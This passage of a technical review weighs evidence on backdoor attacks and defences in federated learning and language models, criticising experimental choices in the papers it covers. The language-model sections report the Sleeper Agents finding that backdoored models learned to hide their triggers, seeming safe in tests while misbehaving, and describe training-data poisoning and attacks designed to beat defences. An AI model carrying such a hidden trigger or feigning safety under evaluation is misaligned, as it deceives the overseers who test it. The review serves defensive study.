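The results for the older purification methods are harder to believe. Fine-Pruning is supposed to stop when clean accuracy has fallen too far, and a sensible defender would stop before a traffic-sign network's accuracy fell to 42.4%. Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy on German traffic signs by less than 4 points in its inventors' tests, compared with 59 points here. Wehbi and colleagues attribute the damage from Fine-Pruning to neuron entanglement, and poison-coupling might also contribute. But poor settings or too little clean data would have the same effect, and the paper doesn't report the settings or the amount of clean data used for the baselines.

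SCRUB-FL needs clean data too, although the paper presents it as a defence that works without any at the server. Its loss depends on the 500 labelled images, which equal only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The bigger problem is that these images came from the test set. If they were also among the 10,000 images used to measure accuracy, and the model had learned all 500 perfectly, its accuracy on the rest would be 76.7% instead of 77.9%. That would not change the ranking, but a real server would need another source of clean labelled images.

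The method also depends on malicious clients cooperating with the defence. Honest clients have no triggered images, so the shared generator can learn about the trigger only from malicious ones. Wehbi and colleagues assume that these clients poison only their data, and otherwise run the detection and train the generator as instructed. A client that controls its own software could send a useless generator instead, and averaging would not protect the server against that. Attackers who knew about the defence might also choose triggers that the two detection tests miss. The experiments include neither kind of attacker, and they use only patch triggers.

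The generator may not be responsible for SCRUB-FL's good results. Clustering always produces a smaller group, so honest clients also flag ordinary images, and at least 60% of the generators in the average come from these clients. When Wehbi and colleagues removed the two detection tests one at a time on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged over the nine conditions rose only from 4.0% to 5.8% without the feature test and to 5.3% without clustering. (The paper's text gives much lower accuracies for one of these conditions than its table does, but the table agrees with the headline results.) They did not run SCRUB-FL without the generator, using only the 500 clean images, or with random images in place of the generated ones, though either experiment would show whether the generator matters.

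The missing comparison with plain fine-tuning is important because clean training alone may remove some federated backdoors. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) reports that a model quickly forgot backdoor data when the remaining clients continued training it, because triggered examples conflict with the clean ones. In 2024 tests by Wu and colleagues, however, the attack success rate was still 77% to 100% after further honest training. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. In experiments by Dao and colleagues, a model forgot the backdoor quickly at a high server learning rate but much more slowly at a low one.

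### Deployed federations

None of these studies reports results from a deployed federation or describes a real backdoor attack on one. Wehbi and colleagues cite an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, as recognition that the threat is real. Such an entry shows that security specialists take a technique seriously, but it doesn't document an attack on a federation or show which defence would have stopped one.

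The simulations also assume more malicious clients than many real federations are likely to have. An attacker would need to control 100,000 devices to make up 10% of a network of a million phones, or 20 to 40 hospitals to make up 20% to 40% of a group of 100. Aggregation defences might do better against fewer attackers, as the results for Bulyan suggest, but any backdoor that remained might be easier to miss afterwards.

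Small choices in a simulation can change how effective an attack appears. When Dao and colleagues selected attackers at random instead of having them all take part together, splitting a trigger among several clients gave an ASR of 37.8%, compared with 58.2% for one complete trigger. The attack's inventors had found splitting more effective. Correcting an error in the published code of another attack made it much weaker. A third attack, which optimises its trigger, had an ASR of up to 60% before any malicious client had started poisoning, so part of its apparent success came from fooling a clean model.

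The benchmark makes some of its tests more realistic by dividing data by the person who produced it, using handwriting from 3,550 people and Reddit comments from 83,293. But its server has no clean data, and none of its 17 defences is designed to remove backdoors from a finished model. The studies that compare both kinds of defence use standard image datasets divided artificially among 20 to 100 clients.

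## Theory and tests against a worst-case attacker

Aggregation defences and purification have different weaknesses, so a server might do better by using both. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux and colleagues propose a theory of which attacks each kind of defence can stop. They test pairs of defences against an attacker who knows the server's rule and reads every honest update before sending a malicious one.

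### Large and small deviations

The theory describes an attack by its deviation $\delta$, the expected distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one in a round:

$$\delta = \Big\lVert \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{i=1}^{n-m} T(w, d_i)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} T(w, d_i \cup b_i)\Big] \Big\rVert_2$$

The last $m$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. $T(w,d)$ is the update a client gets by training the shared model $w$ on data $d$, and $b_i$ stands for the triggered examples that malicious client $i$ adds. If the average honest update is (1.0, 0.2) and the average malicious one is (1.3, 0.6), they differ by (0.3, 0.4) and the deviation is 0.5.

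Aggregation defences work best against updates that lie far from the honest majority, because the server can easily reject them or limit their effect. But the server has to accept some updates for the model to learn, so a malicious update close enough to the honest ones gets through.

Removal works best when the backdoor has barely changed the weights. A few steps of fine-tuning can then undo it, whereas undoing a large change takes so much training on the server's small dataset that the model loses much of what it learned from the clients.

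Suppose an aggregation defence stops every attack with a deviation above 2.0, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below 1.2:

| Deviation | Aggregation defence alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Backdoor gets in | Backdoor removed | Backdoor removed |
| 1.6 | Backdoor gets in | Backdoor survives | Backdoor survives |
| 3.0 | Backdoor kept out | Backdoor survives | Backdoor kept out |

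An attacker can beat this pair only with a deviation between 1.2 and 2.0. If the aggregation defence works above $\delta_1$ and removal works below $\delta_2$, this gap disappears when $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences meets this condition. Two defences of the same kind, such as fine-tuning and pruning, would both fail against large deviations.

They base these relationships on how neural networks generally train, but don't prove them, and there is some evidence against them. In centrally trained networks, Min and colleagues found that fine-tuning failed more often when the attacker had poisoned fewer images, although lighter poisoning should normally change the weights less. Whether a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend on the features it uses as well as on how far it has moved the weights. The deviation in one round also doesn't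 show how far small changes in the same direction can move the model over many rounds.

### Clipped super-fine-tuning

To remove backdoors, Fenaux and colleagues first tried super-fine-tuning, which alternates between high and low learning rates. On federated models, the high rate often made the gradients grow out of control and destroyed the weights. The team suggests that either the method is very sensitive to its settings or federated models respond to it differently from centrally trained ones.

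Clipped super-fine-tuning limits the length of the gradient before each step, much as norm clipping limits a client's update. With a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient of length 50 would normally move the weights by 5, but a limit of 1 reduces that to 0.1.

In the main tests, the server trained for 100 epochs on 2,000 clean images, which is 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set and slightly fewer than one client held. Using more images brought almost no further benefit. The best limit depended mainly on the number of images, which makes it easier to choose without knowing the trigger.

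The server also has to decide which epoch's model to keep. Fenaux and colleagues found that the epoch with the highest clean accuracy had an attack success rate (ASR) below 50% in all 12 combinations they checked. This is only mildly reassuring, because 50% is a high limit and another epoch might have had a much lower ASR with only slightly lower accuracy.

### Twenty clients and a fully informed attacker

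In the main experiment, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. They prepared an attack targeting each defence's weakness, and counted the defence as broken if the attack success rate went above 50%. One defence, Multi-Metrics, compares updates by two kinds of distance and by angle, then averages the most typical 30%. Another, median-of-means, divides the clients into random groups, averages the updates in each group and takes the median of those averages for every weight.

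The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). The last column shows results with eight malicious clients if the pair withstood that many, and otherwise with the number that defeated it.

| Aggregation defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Alone, 8 malicious clients | Malicious clients needed after adding fine-tuning | Result with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
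| FLAME | 2 | 80.1% / 98.3% | More than 8 | 74.9% / 13.7% |
| Krum | 1 | 79.9% / 100% | More than 8 | 76.0% / 26.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 78.6% / 99.3% | More than 8 | 79.6% / 35.5% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 86.3% / 100% | 4 | 83.5% / 67.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 84.3% / 100% | 2 | 79.1% / 84.7% |
| None | 1 | 84.6% / 100% | 1 | 79.0% / 87.5% |

FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics each failed completely against eight attackers when used alone, and so did fine-tuning. Adding fine-tuning to each of the three defences greatly improved it, so the benefit must come from the combination, as the theory predicts.

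Median-of-means fits the theory less well, because the attack that broke it used very large updates, which an aggregation defence is supposed to stop. The median limits the change in each weight, but small changes to millions of weights add up. Limiting an attacker's influence therefore protects less well than rejecting the attacker. A server can't tell from the theory alone which pairs will work.

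The three successful pairs also withstood eight attackers when the clients had moderately different data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), with an ASR of 12.6% for FLAME, 19.9% for Krum and 37.9% for Multi-Metrics. On handwritten digits, the ASR was between 11.7% and 37.1%. Against four standard attacks that didn't adapt to the defence, the ASR was at most about 4%, except for an attack that tries to replace the whole shared model, which reached 21.7% against the Krum pair. This is odd because that attack has a large deviation, so Krum should handle it well.

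### How strong the evidence is

The surviving pairs are "undefeated" only by a generous standard. With Multi-Metrics, more than a third of triggered images still got the attacker's label, which may be enough for an attacker who wants a car to ignore a stop sign. Lin and colleagues counted a purification method as successful only if the ASR was below 20% and accuracy fell by less than 10 points. By that standard, only the FLAME pair would pass, and narrowly, because its accuracy was 9.8 points lower than that of the undefended model with eight attackers.

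Accuracy fell from about 85% to 75–80%. Fenaux and colleagues describe this loss as minimal, which is hard to accept. The loss was larger with non-IID data, where accuracy ended between 70.1% and 74.3%. On the digits, an easy task, accuracy stayed above 97%.

A more basic problem is that the attacks were designed to beat only the aggregation defence in each pair, not the fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues argue that these are also the strongest possible attacks on the pair. They reason that an attacker who can get past the aggregation defence should use the largest deviation it will accept, because a larger deviation is also harder to remove. But two updates with the same deviation can differ in how well their backdoors survive fine-tuning, so an attacker who prepared for both defences might do better. The experiments don't include such an attacker.

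The argument also requires the original attacks to be optimal against the aggregation defences. Some of these attacks were found by numerical optimisation, which does not guarantee that they are optimal. The survival of three pairs is therefore good evidence that combining defences helps, but much weaker evidence that no attacker could succeed.

Less theory is needed to show that a single defence fails, since one successful attack is enough. The paper's claim to break 13 defences is still too broad, because the researchers tested attacks on only seven. They expect MASA, which makes each client's model unlearn the ordinary task, to fail in the same way as Krum and Multi-Metrics, but they didn't test it.

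FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics need access to individual updates, so none of the successful pairs is compatible with ordinary secure aggregation. Norm clipping is more suitable. In 2019, Sun and colleagues considered it an open problem to prove efficiently that a hidden update is within the norm limit, but Fenaux and colleagues say zero-knowledge proofs can now do this without revealing the update. Paired with fine-tuning, norm clipping kept accuracy at 83.5% but failed when four of the 20 clients were malicious. The pair may be enough for a federation that expects only one or two attackers.

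### What CRFL guarantees

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen et al., 2021) introduced the first general method for training federated models with a proven guarantee against backdoors. The guarantee relies on a majority vote among noisy copies of the finished model.

A simplified calculation shows why noise can give a guarantee. Suppose an attack moves the final weights a distance $D$ from where honest training would have left them, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of noisy copies that give any particular answer can then change by at most

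$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $D$ is 0.02 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the limit is about 8 percentage points. If 90% of the clean model's copies would answer "stop sign", at least 82% of the attacked model's copies do too, so the vote doesn't change. With a $\sigma$ of only 0.01, the limit is 68 points, which could leave "stop sign" with just 22% of the votes.

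CRFL calculates a radius for each test input. As Fang and Chen explain, the model's prediction for that input stays the same as long as the magnitude of the backdoor in the training data is below the radius. If three images have radii of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.1, a backdoor of magnitude 0.5 can't change the predictions for the last two, but it might change the first. The guarantee covers only changes to the prediction, so an input that a model trained without the backdoor would misclassify can still get the wrong label.

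The radius also depends on the number of attackers, the share of their data that they poison and the number of training iterations. The server's operator can't observe the first two, so has to assume limits on them. The guarantee is unlikely to help much against an attack like the one with pictures of Southwest planes, which uses naturally unusual images instead of a small added pattern.

Useful radii are hard to achieve. In Fang and Chen's tests, noise strong enough for the radius to cover the trigger greatly reduced accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) lists radii of −0.28 to 0.42 for CRFL in eight settings. A negative radius provides no guarantee. In the two settings where CRFL had radii of −0.28 and 0.15, the paper's own method had radii of about 4.6 and 4.5, with accuracy of 73.4% and 76.8%. That would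 be a major improvement, but the method's inventors ran the comparison.

### Backdoors that no test can detect

Theory also sets limits on what a defender can achieve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that an untrusted trainer can hide a backdoor so well that finding it would require breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. With a secret key, the trainer can make a small change to any input and switch the model's answer. They proved two versions:

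| | Tester can only query the model | Tester sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models affected | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice or hidden-pattern problems are hard to solve |
| What the trainer controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

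In the version where the tester sees everything, the trainer can plant the backdoor while using exactly the agreed algorithm and data. Checking the algorithm and data would not reveal the backdoor unless the client also controlled or verified the random numbers used in training. No anomaly test, including the one in Neural Cleanse, could reliably detect such a model.

A related theorem shows that any network can be rewritten as one that gives the same answers, is only one layer deeper and has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so fine-tuning by gradient descent never changes its weights. A defender would notice this immediately, and could try training a fresh network on the model's answers to clean inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can both survive fine-tuning and remain undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

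These results matter most to people who outsource training or download a finished model. An ordinary federated client controls neither the server's random numbers nor the final weights, so the constructions don't directly apply to a malicious client. The results also don't show that backdoors planted through poisoned data are undetectable.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a limit on how well backdoors planted by data poisoning can hide. The result applies when the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned data. If training on that data teaches the model the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

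Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 numbers and four language models. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than chance.

The result assumes the defender has representative triggered examples, which real defenders usually lack. It also doesn't cover a federated client that manipulates its update directly, since information about the trigger can then reach the model other than through labels. Recovering the rule would make backdoor unlearning much easier, but removing the behaviour is a separate task.

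Another approach is to detect triggered inputs as they arrive. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They found that with unlimited computing power, defending is as hard as learning the original task. With limited computing power, defending can be easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which hides how a program works while preserving what it does.

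### Removal without detection

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, adapt an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a randomly chosen 15% of inputs. To calculate 27 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other results:

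1. 27 + 60 = 87
2. 45 − 60 = 85 (modulo 100)
3. 87 + 85 = 72 (modulo 100)

This gives the right answer without asking for 27 + 45. Each step has a 15% chance of being wrong, so all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

The same idea works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. The defender queries the model at two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input and extrapolates to that input. Suppose the model predicts 7 and 11 at points 3 and 5 units along the line from the input. The predictions rise by 2 per unit, so the extrapolated value at the input is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1, even if the backdoored model would have predicted 50 there. The defender repeats this with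 other lines and takes the median.

The method chooses the points so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. The model must be accurate on most such inputs, or its owner would have rejected it. Adding noise to the suspicious input, by contrast, produces only nearby inputs, and an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs on all of them without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy.

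Extrapolation magnifies ordinary errors. In the basic method, the model's errors on most inputs must be about $20n$ times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where $n$ is the number of input features. With 100 features, they must be about 2,000 times smaller. An improved version makes this factor grow more slowly with $n$ when the noise in the true labels is harmless. The basic method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't increase with $n$, whereas learning a linear model from scratch needs at least on the order of $n$ examples.

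Goldwasser and colleagues count a defence as successful if it produces essentially the same answers whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Their proofs hold however the attacker planted the backdoor. The defender can check the model's accuracy with fresh samples, but must also know that the true task has a suitable structure. The proofs cover tasks close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. For polynomials, error magnification grows rapidly with the degree.

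Nobody knows how to describe image recognition in such terms, so the method can't yet replace purification for the networks in most backdoor experiments. But for a simple enough task, a federated server could use it even under secure aggregation, because the method needs only the finished model's outputs.

### Waiting for honest updates to wash out the backdoor

Continued honest training can gradually weaken a backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a contest between malicious and honest training steps. The network's owner gives each step to a single outside trainer, so updates are not averaged as they are in federated learning. The trainer is malicious with probability $p$ and honest with probability $q = 1-p$. It takes $\tau$ malicious steps to plant the backdoor, and $\pi + 1$ honest steps in a row to bring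 its attack success rate below a chosen threshold.

The model is a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of each change depends only on the current state. Once the backdoor works, the expected number of steps before honest training suppresses it is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1-q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

If $\mu_I'$ is the expected number of steps before the attacker restores the backdoor, the backdoor works for a share $\mu_A / (\mu_A + \mu_I')$ of the time in the long run. In the attacker's best case, honest steps don't undo a partly planted backdoor, and $\mu_I' = 1/p$. In the attacker's worst case, a single honest step erases all partial progress, and $\mu_I' = 1/p^{\tau}$.

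For a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18, Seddik and colleagues estimated that $\tau$ was 2 and $\pi$ was 27, so planting the backdoor was far quicker than removing it. With 10% malicious trainers, these values give a $\mu_A$ of about 181 steps, and a $\mu_I'$ of 10 in the attacker's best case or 100 in the worst. The backdoor would work between 64% and 95% of the time, so honest training alone offers little protection even when 90% of trainers are honest.

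The owner therefore also checks a random 10% of the steps. The simulated check catches 90% of the malicious updates it examines, rejects them and reduces the trainer's chance of selection. If half of the trainers are malicious, rejection alone lowers the chance of a successful malicious step only from 50% to 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 45.5%, so most of the protection has to come from selecting attackers less often. Each detection cuts a trainer's selection weight by a fifth, so ten detections reduce it to about 11% of its original value. As training continues indefinitely, the attackers' chance of selection approaches zero.

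In the experiment on CIFAR-10, 50 of the 100 trainers were malicious and training continued for 10,000 steps. Honest training without checks left the attack success rate at 99.5%. Adding the checks reduced it to 7.2%, left accuracy unchanged at about 80%, and increased computing time by an estimated 2.8%.

This guarantee depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end. An attacker who knew the date could wait and poison the last few steps, leaving no time for honest training or penalties to work. The owner can keep the date secret if they train the model only once, but probably not if they release updates on a regular schedule.

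The checks are even harder to transfer to federated learning. Seddik and colleagues assume that the owner can verify a step against the data used for it, but a federated server doesn't have the clients' data. The server could exclude known attackers and let honest clients continue training, but in tests by Wu and colleagues, this left the backdoor largely intact.

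## Evidence from language models

Many of the defences described so far depend on an image classifier having a fixed list of possible answers. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a patch for each class. A language model that writes free text has no such list. A backdoor might make the model obey harmful requests, switch to another language or produce nonsense, and the model can word each of these in many ways. The trigger might be a made-up word, an ordinary phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style. Searching for the trigger is also harder because a defender can't change a word by a tiny amount to see how the output changes, as they can with the brightness of a pixel.

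### Backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an early test of whether safety training removes such backdoors. They trained language models to behave normally until a harmless-looking trigger appeared, then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors persisted through all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they seemed safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

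This differs from the results of I-BAU and SAU on images, where training against approximate triggers weakened the backdoor. The difference may be due to how closely the approximations matched the real trigger. If none of the training inputs activates the backdoor the way the trigger does, the model can learn to ignore those inputs and keep responding to the trigger.

According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), backdoors in the experiment were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. In the models trained to reason this way, the backdoors persisted even after further training had removed the written-out reasoning.

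### Clean training after poisoned pretraining

A backdoor can also enter during pretraining, when a model learns from text collected from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made them write gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016%, so adding more clean data didn't dilute the backdoor. When the team fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, success also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

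Training on clean data after the poisoned data weakens a backdoor somewhat. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, that made it switch from English to German. Once the attack success rate (ASR) was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The ASR fell slowly, by an amount that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training. In one case, the ASR fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps.

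Souly and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from only three cases, but all three backdoors worked almost perfectly before the clean training, so a defender can't use the initial ASR to predict how long a backdoor will last. The absorption model of Seddik and colleagues requires an estimate of how many honest steps suppress a backdoor, and this would probably have to be estimated again for each way of mixing in the poison.

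### Unlearning a shift in the embeddings

A defender who can't list the possible outputs can work with embeddings instead, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text internally. *BEEAR* (2024) uses the observation that a trigger shifts these embeddings in roughly the same way whatever the rest of the prompt contains. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, a trigger moves three prompts as follows:

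| Prompt | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 0.2) | (1.5, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.1) |
| B | (0.3, 0.9) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.5, −0.1) |
| C | (0.6, 0.5) | (1.1, 0.4) | (0.5, −0.1) |

A defender who can find a shift close to (0.5, −0.1) doesn't need to know the words that cause it. BEEAR nests one task inside another, much as I-BAU does for images. The inner task is to find a shift that produces unwanted behaviour, and the outer task is to train the model to behave properly despite it. The defender supplies a small set of behaviours to look for, but doesn't have to assume anything about the trigger.

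The paper reports that BEEAR weakened a variety of backdoors while keeping the models helpful. It recommends using the method routinely before release, even on models that may have no backdoor. One limitation is that defenders must specify which behaviours to look for. A defender who looks only for obedience to harmful requests might miss a backdoor that switches the language or adds subtle errors to code.

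### Pruning attention heads

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways to prune attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how each word draws on the others. Despite its title, it tests only BERT, an older and much smaller kind of model, on classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that write free text.

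The most effective method against one of the two attacks gives each head $h$ in layer $l$ an importance score:

$$I_h^l = \sum_{\text{batches}} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{h,\text{key}}^l} \right\rVert_2$$

The score measures how strongly the error $L$ on clean sentences depends on one set of the head's weights, $W_{h,\text{key}}^l$. The defender deletes the least important heads until accuracy falls below 85%, restores the most important heads deleted in the last step, and fine-tunes the pruned model. As in Fine-Pruning, the defender assumes that the backdoor uses parts of the model that clean data hardly needs. Another method uses reinforcement learning to choose the heads.

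One attack used an unusual sentence structure as its trigger, and the other used a style resembling the Bible or poetry. The table lists clean accuracy and the label flip rate, which is the share of negative sentences containing the trigger that the model classified as positive.

| Method | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.9% / 41.7% | 92.3% / 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 91.5% / 33.4% | 91.3% / 28.2% |
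| Pruning by gradient | 91.6% / 31.7% | 91.3% / 30.3% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 92.7% / 35.5% | 92.8% / 28.1% |

Pruning looks useful compared with plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate worked nearly as well. The best pruning results were only 1.6 and 0.1 percentage points lower, and the results at the higher learning rate had standard deviations of almost 4 points. Pruning by reinforcement learning did keep slightly more accuracy.

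About three in ten triggered sentences still got the wrong label after the best treatment. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, since rewriting a review in Biblical style can confuse a clean model too, but Chapagain and colleagues do not report its error rate. They had more than 60,000 clean sentences for fine-tuning, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the weak results.

### Pruning neurons that respond to a reconstructed trigger

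The method developed by Li and colleagues, DeCNIP, is for models that write free text. It targets backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. When they added the trigger to such requests, the model's internal activations became more like those for harmless requests. DeCNIP therefore searches for a short string $m$ that makes the model respond to harmful requests $x$ as it does to harmless ones $y$:

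$$m^* = \arg\min_m \sum_{x,y} \mathrm{CE}\big(f(m \oplus x),\, f(y)\big)$$

The function $f$ gives the model's output probabilities, $m \oplus x$ is the request with the string in front, and CE (cross-entropy) measures how different the two outputs are. The strings the search finds usually look like random characters and have little relation to the attacker's trigger, but they work about as well.

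DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, with its activation when the string is present. It selects a neuron if the activation rises by enough in both absolute and relative terms, or, in some parts of the network, if it changes sign and moves far enough. With the settings for Llama-2-7B, the limits are 1 and 25%:

| Neuron | Ordinary requests | With the string | Change | Selected? |
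|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 (75%) | Yes |
| B | 10.0 | 11.2 | +1.2 (12%) | No, the relative change is too small |
| C | −0.6 | 0.9 | +1.5, with a change of sign | Yes, where the sign rule applies |

DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the selected neurons by a small factor instead of deleting them. This affects about 0.1% of neurons on average. The paper gives the factor as 0.01 in its list of settings and 0.1 in its text. The discrepancy matters to anyone using the method, because very small factors badly damaged the models' ordinary abilities.

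Li and colleagues tested four attacks, including one based on *Sleeper Agents*, with 712 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if one model judged the answer unsafe and another confirmed that it followed the request. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR). "Ordinary pruning" was originally a way to make models smaller, and safety fine-tuning trains on examples of safe answers. The last column gives DeCNIP's results, first with reconstructed triggers and then with the original ones.

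| Model | No defence | Ordinary pruning | Safety fine-tuning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 54.1% | 9.4% / 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 52.7% | 0.3% / 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 2.1% | 4.4% / 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 1.2% | 0.4% / 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 3.1% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Average | 65.2% | 29.9% | 22.6% | 2.9% / 2.5% |

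After DeCNIP, the models kept about 97% of their performance in tests of conversation, programming and following instructions. On the larger Llama-2-70B, the average attack success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

DeCNIP has the lowest average ASR, but safety fine-tuning was about as effective on three of the five models. The 22.6% average for safety fine-tuning comes almost entirely from the two Llama models. On each of the other three, the average over the four attacks was at most 3.1%, so even the backdoor based on *Sleeper Agents* can't have had an ASR much above 12%. General safety training can therefore remove some backdoors of this kind, at least from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

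The triggers in these tests may have been unusually easy to reconstruct. On Llama-2-7B, fragments of the original triggers activated the backdoor 30% to 70% of the time. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors that hardly ever responded to similar but incorrect triggers. A trigger search might do worse against such backdoors because fewer strings would activate them.

Li and colleagues also kept a reconstructed string only if its attack success rate was at least 90% of the original trigger's, but a real defender couldn't measure the original trigger's rate. Because the search compares harmful requests with harmless ones, it would probably miss a backdoor that makes the model switch languages. Retraining on a few triggered examples brought backdoors back in purified image models, but the main experiments don't include this test.

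### A search model that resisted purification

Language models often rely on a retriever, a separate model that finds relevant documents. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies an attack on agents that search repeatedly before answering a question. A malicious supplier provides a retriever that works normally on most questions but returns unhelpful documents when a question contains the trigger. The attack leaves the agent and the documents unchanged.

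The quality of the agent's answers was measured with an F1 score, which compares the words in each answer with those in the correct one. A successful repair would raise the score on triggered questions to about the level for clean ones. Three treatments were tried with 27,500 clean training examples. The first was plain fine-tuning, and the second set the smallest 30% of the weights in certain layers to zero before fine-tuning. In the third, the defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to unlearn it, hoping to disrupt the original one too. The second backdoor can lead to many different documents or to just one.

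The table gives F1 scores on clean and triggered questions from two datasets. The third treatment started from a different backdoored model, so it has its own baseline.

| Treatment | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None, first model | 54.0% / 25.6% | 72.4% / 46.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 55.5% / 25.5% | 70.6% / 47.5% |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2% / 25.5% | 71.7% / 47.6% |
| None, second model | 57.0% / 28.1% | 71.2% / 48.7% |
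| Planting and unlearning, many documents | 53.6% / 27.5% | 70.6% / 47.7% |
| Planting and unlearning, one document | 56.0% / 26.0% | 71.0% / 48.0% |

None of the treatments repaired the retriever, even though the table shows each one at the training length that gave its best triggered score. Fine-tuning for up to 30 epochs did not consistently help. In the one-document version, the second backdoor's success rate was 100% after planting and 0% after unlearning, but the original backdoor still worked, so removing a known backdoor isn't evidence that an unknown one has gone.

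Xu and colleagues also found that a short round of planting and unlearning made the original backdoor harder to detect without making it much less effective. In a test on new questions, one detector's score for separating clean from triggered inputs fell from 46.5 to 29.3, where 0 is chance and 50 is perfect separation. A lower detection score after purification could therefore mean that the backdoor is hidden rather than gone.

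These failures don't rule out purifying retrievers in other ways. The pruning removed small weights rather than neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, and the fine-tuning used a single low learning rate, although raising the learning rate made a large difference in image networks. The third treatment was adapted from a method for image classifiers. Xu and colleagues mention several 2026 defences that plant and remove backdoors in language models, but they did not test those defences in their original settings.

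### Poisoned data in federated instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a language model on examples of requests and good answers. In the federated version, organisations usually keep the original model fixed and train small extra matrices, called LoRA modules, so that they send much less to the server. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) considered a threat that most aggregation defences don't address, in which all the clients are honest but outsiders have slipped poisoned examples into the data that many clients collect.

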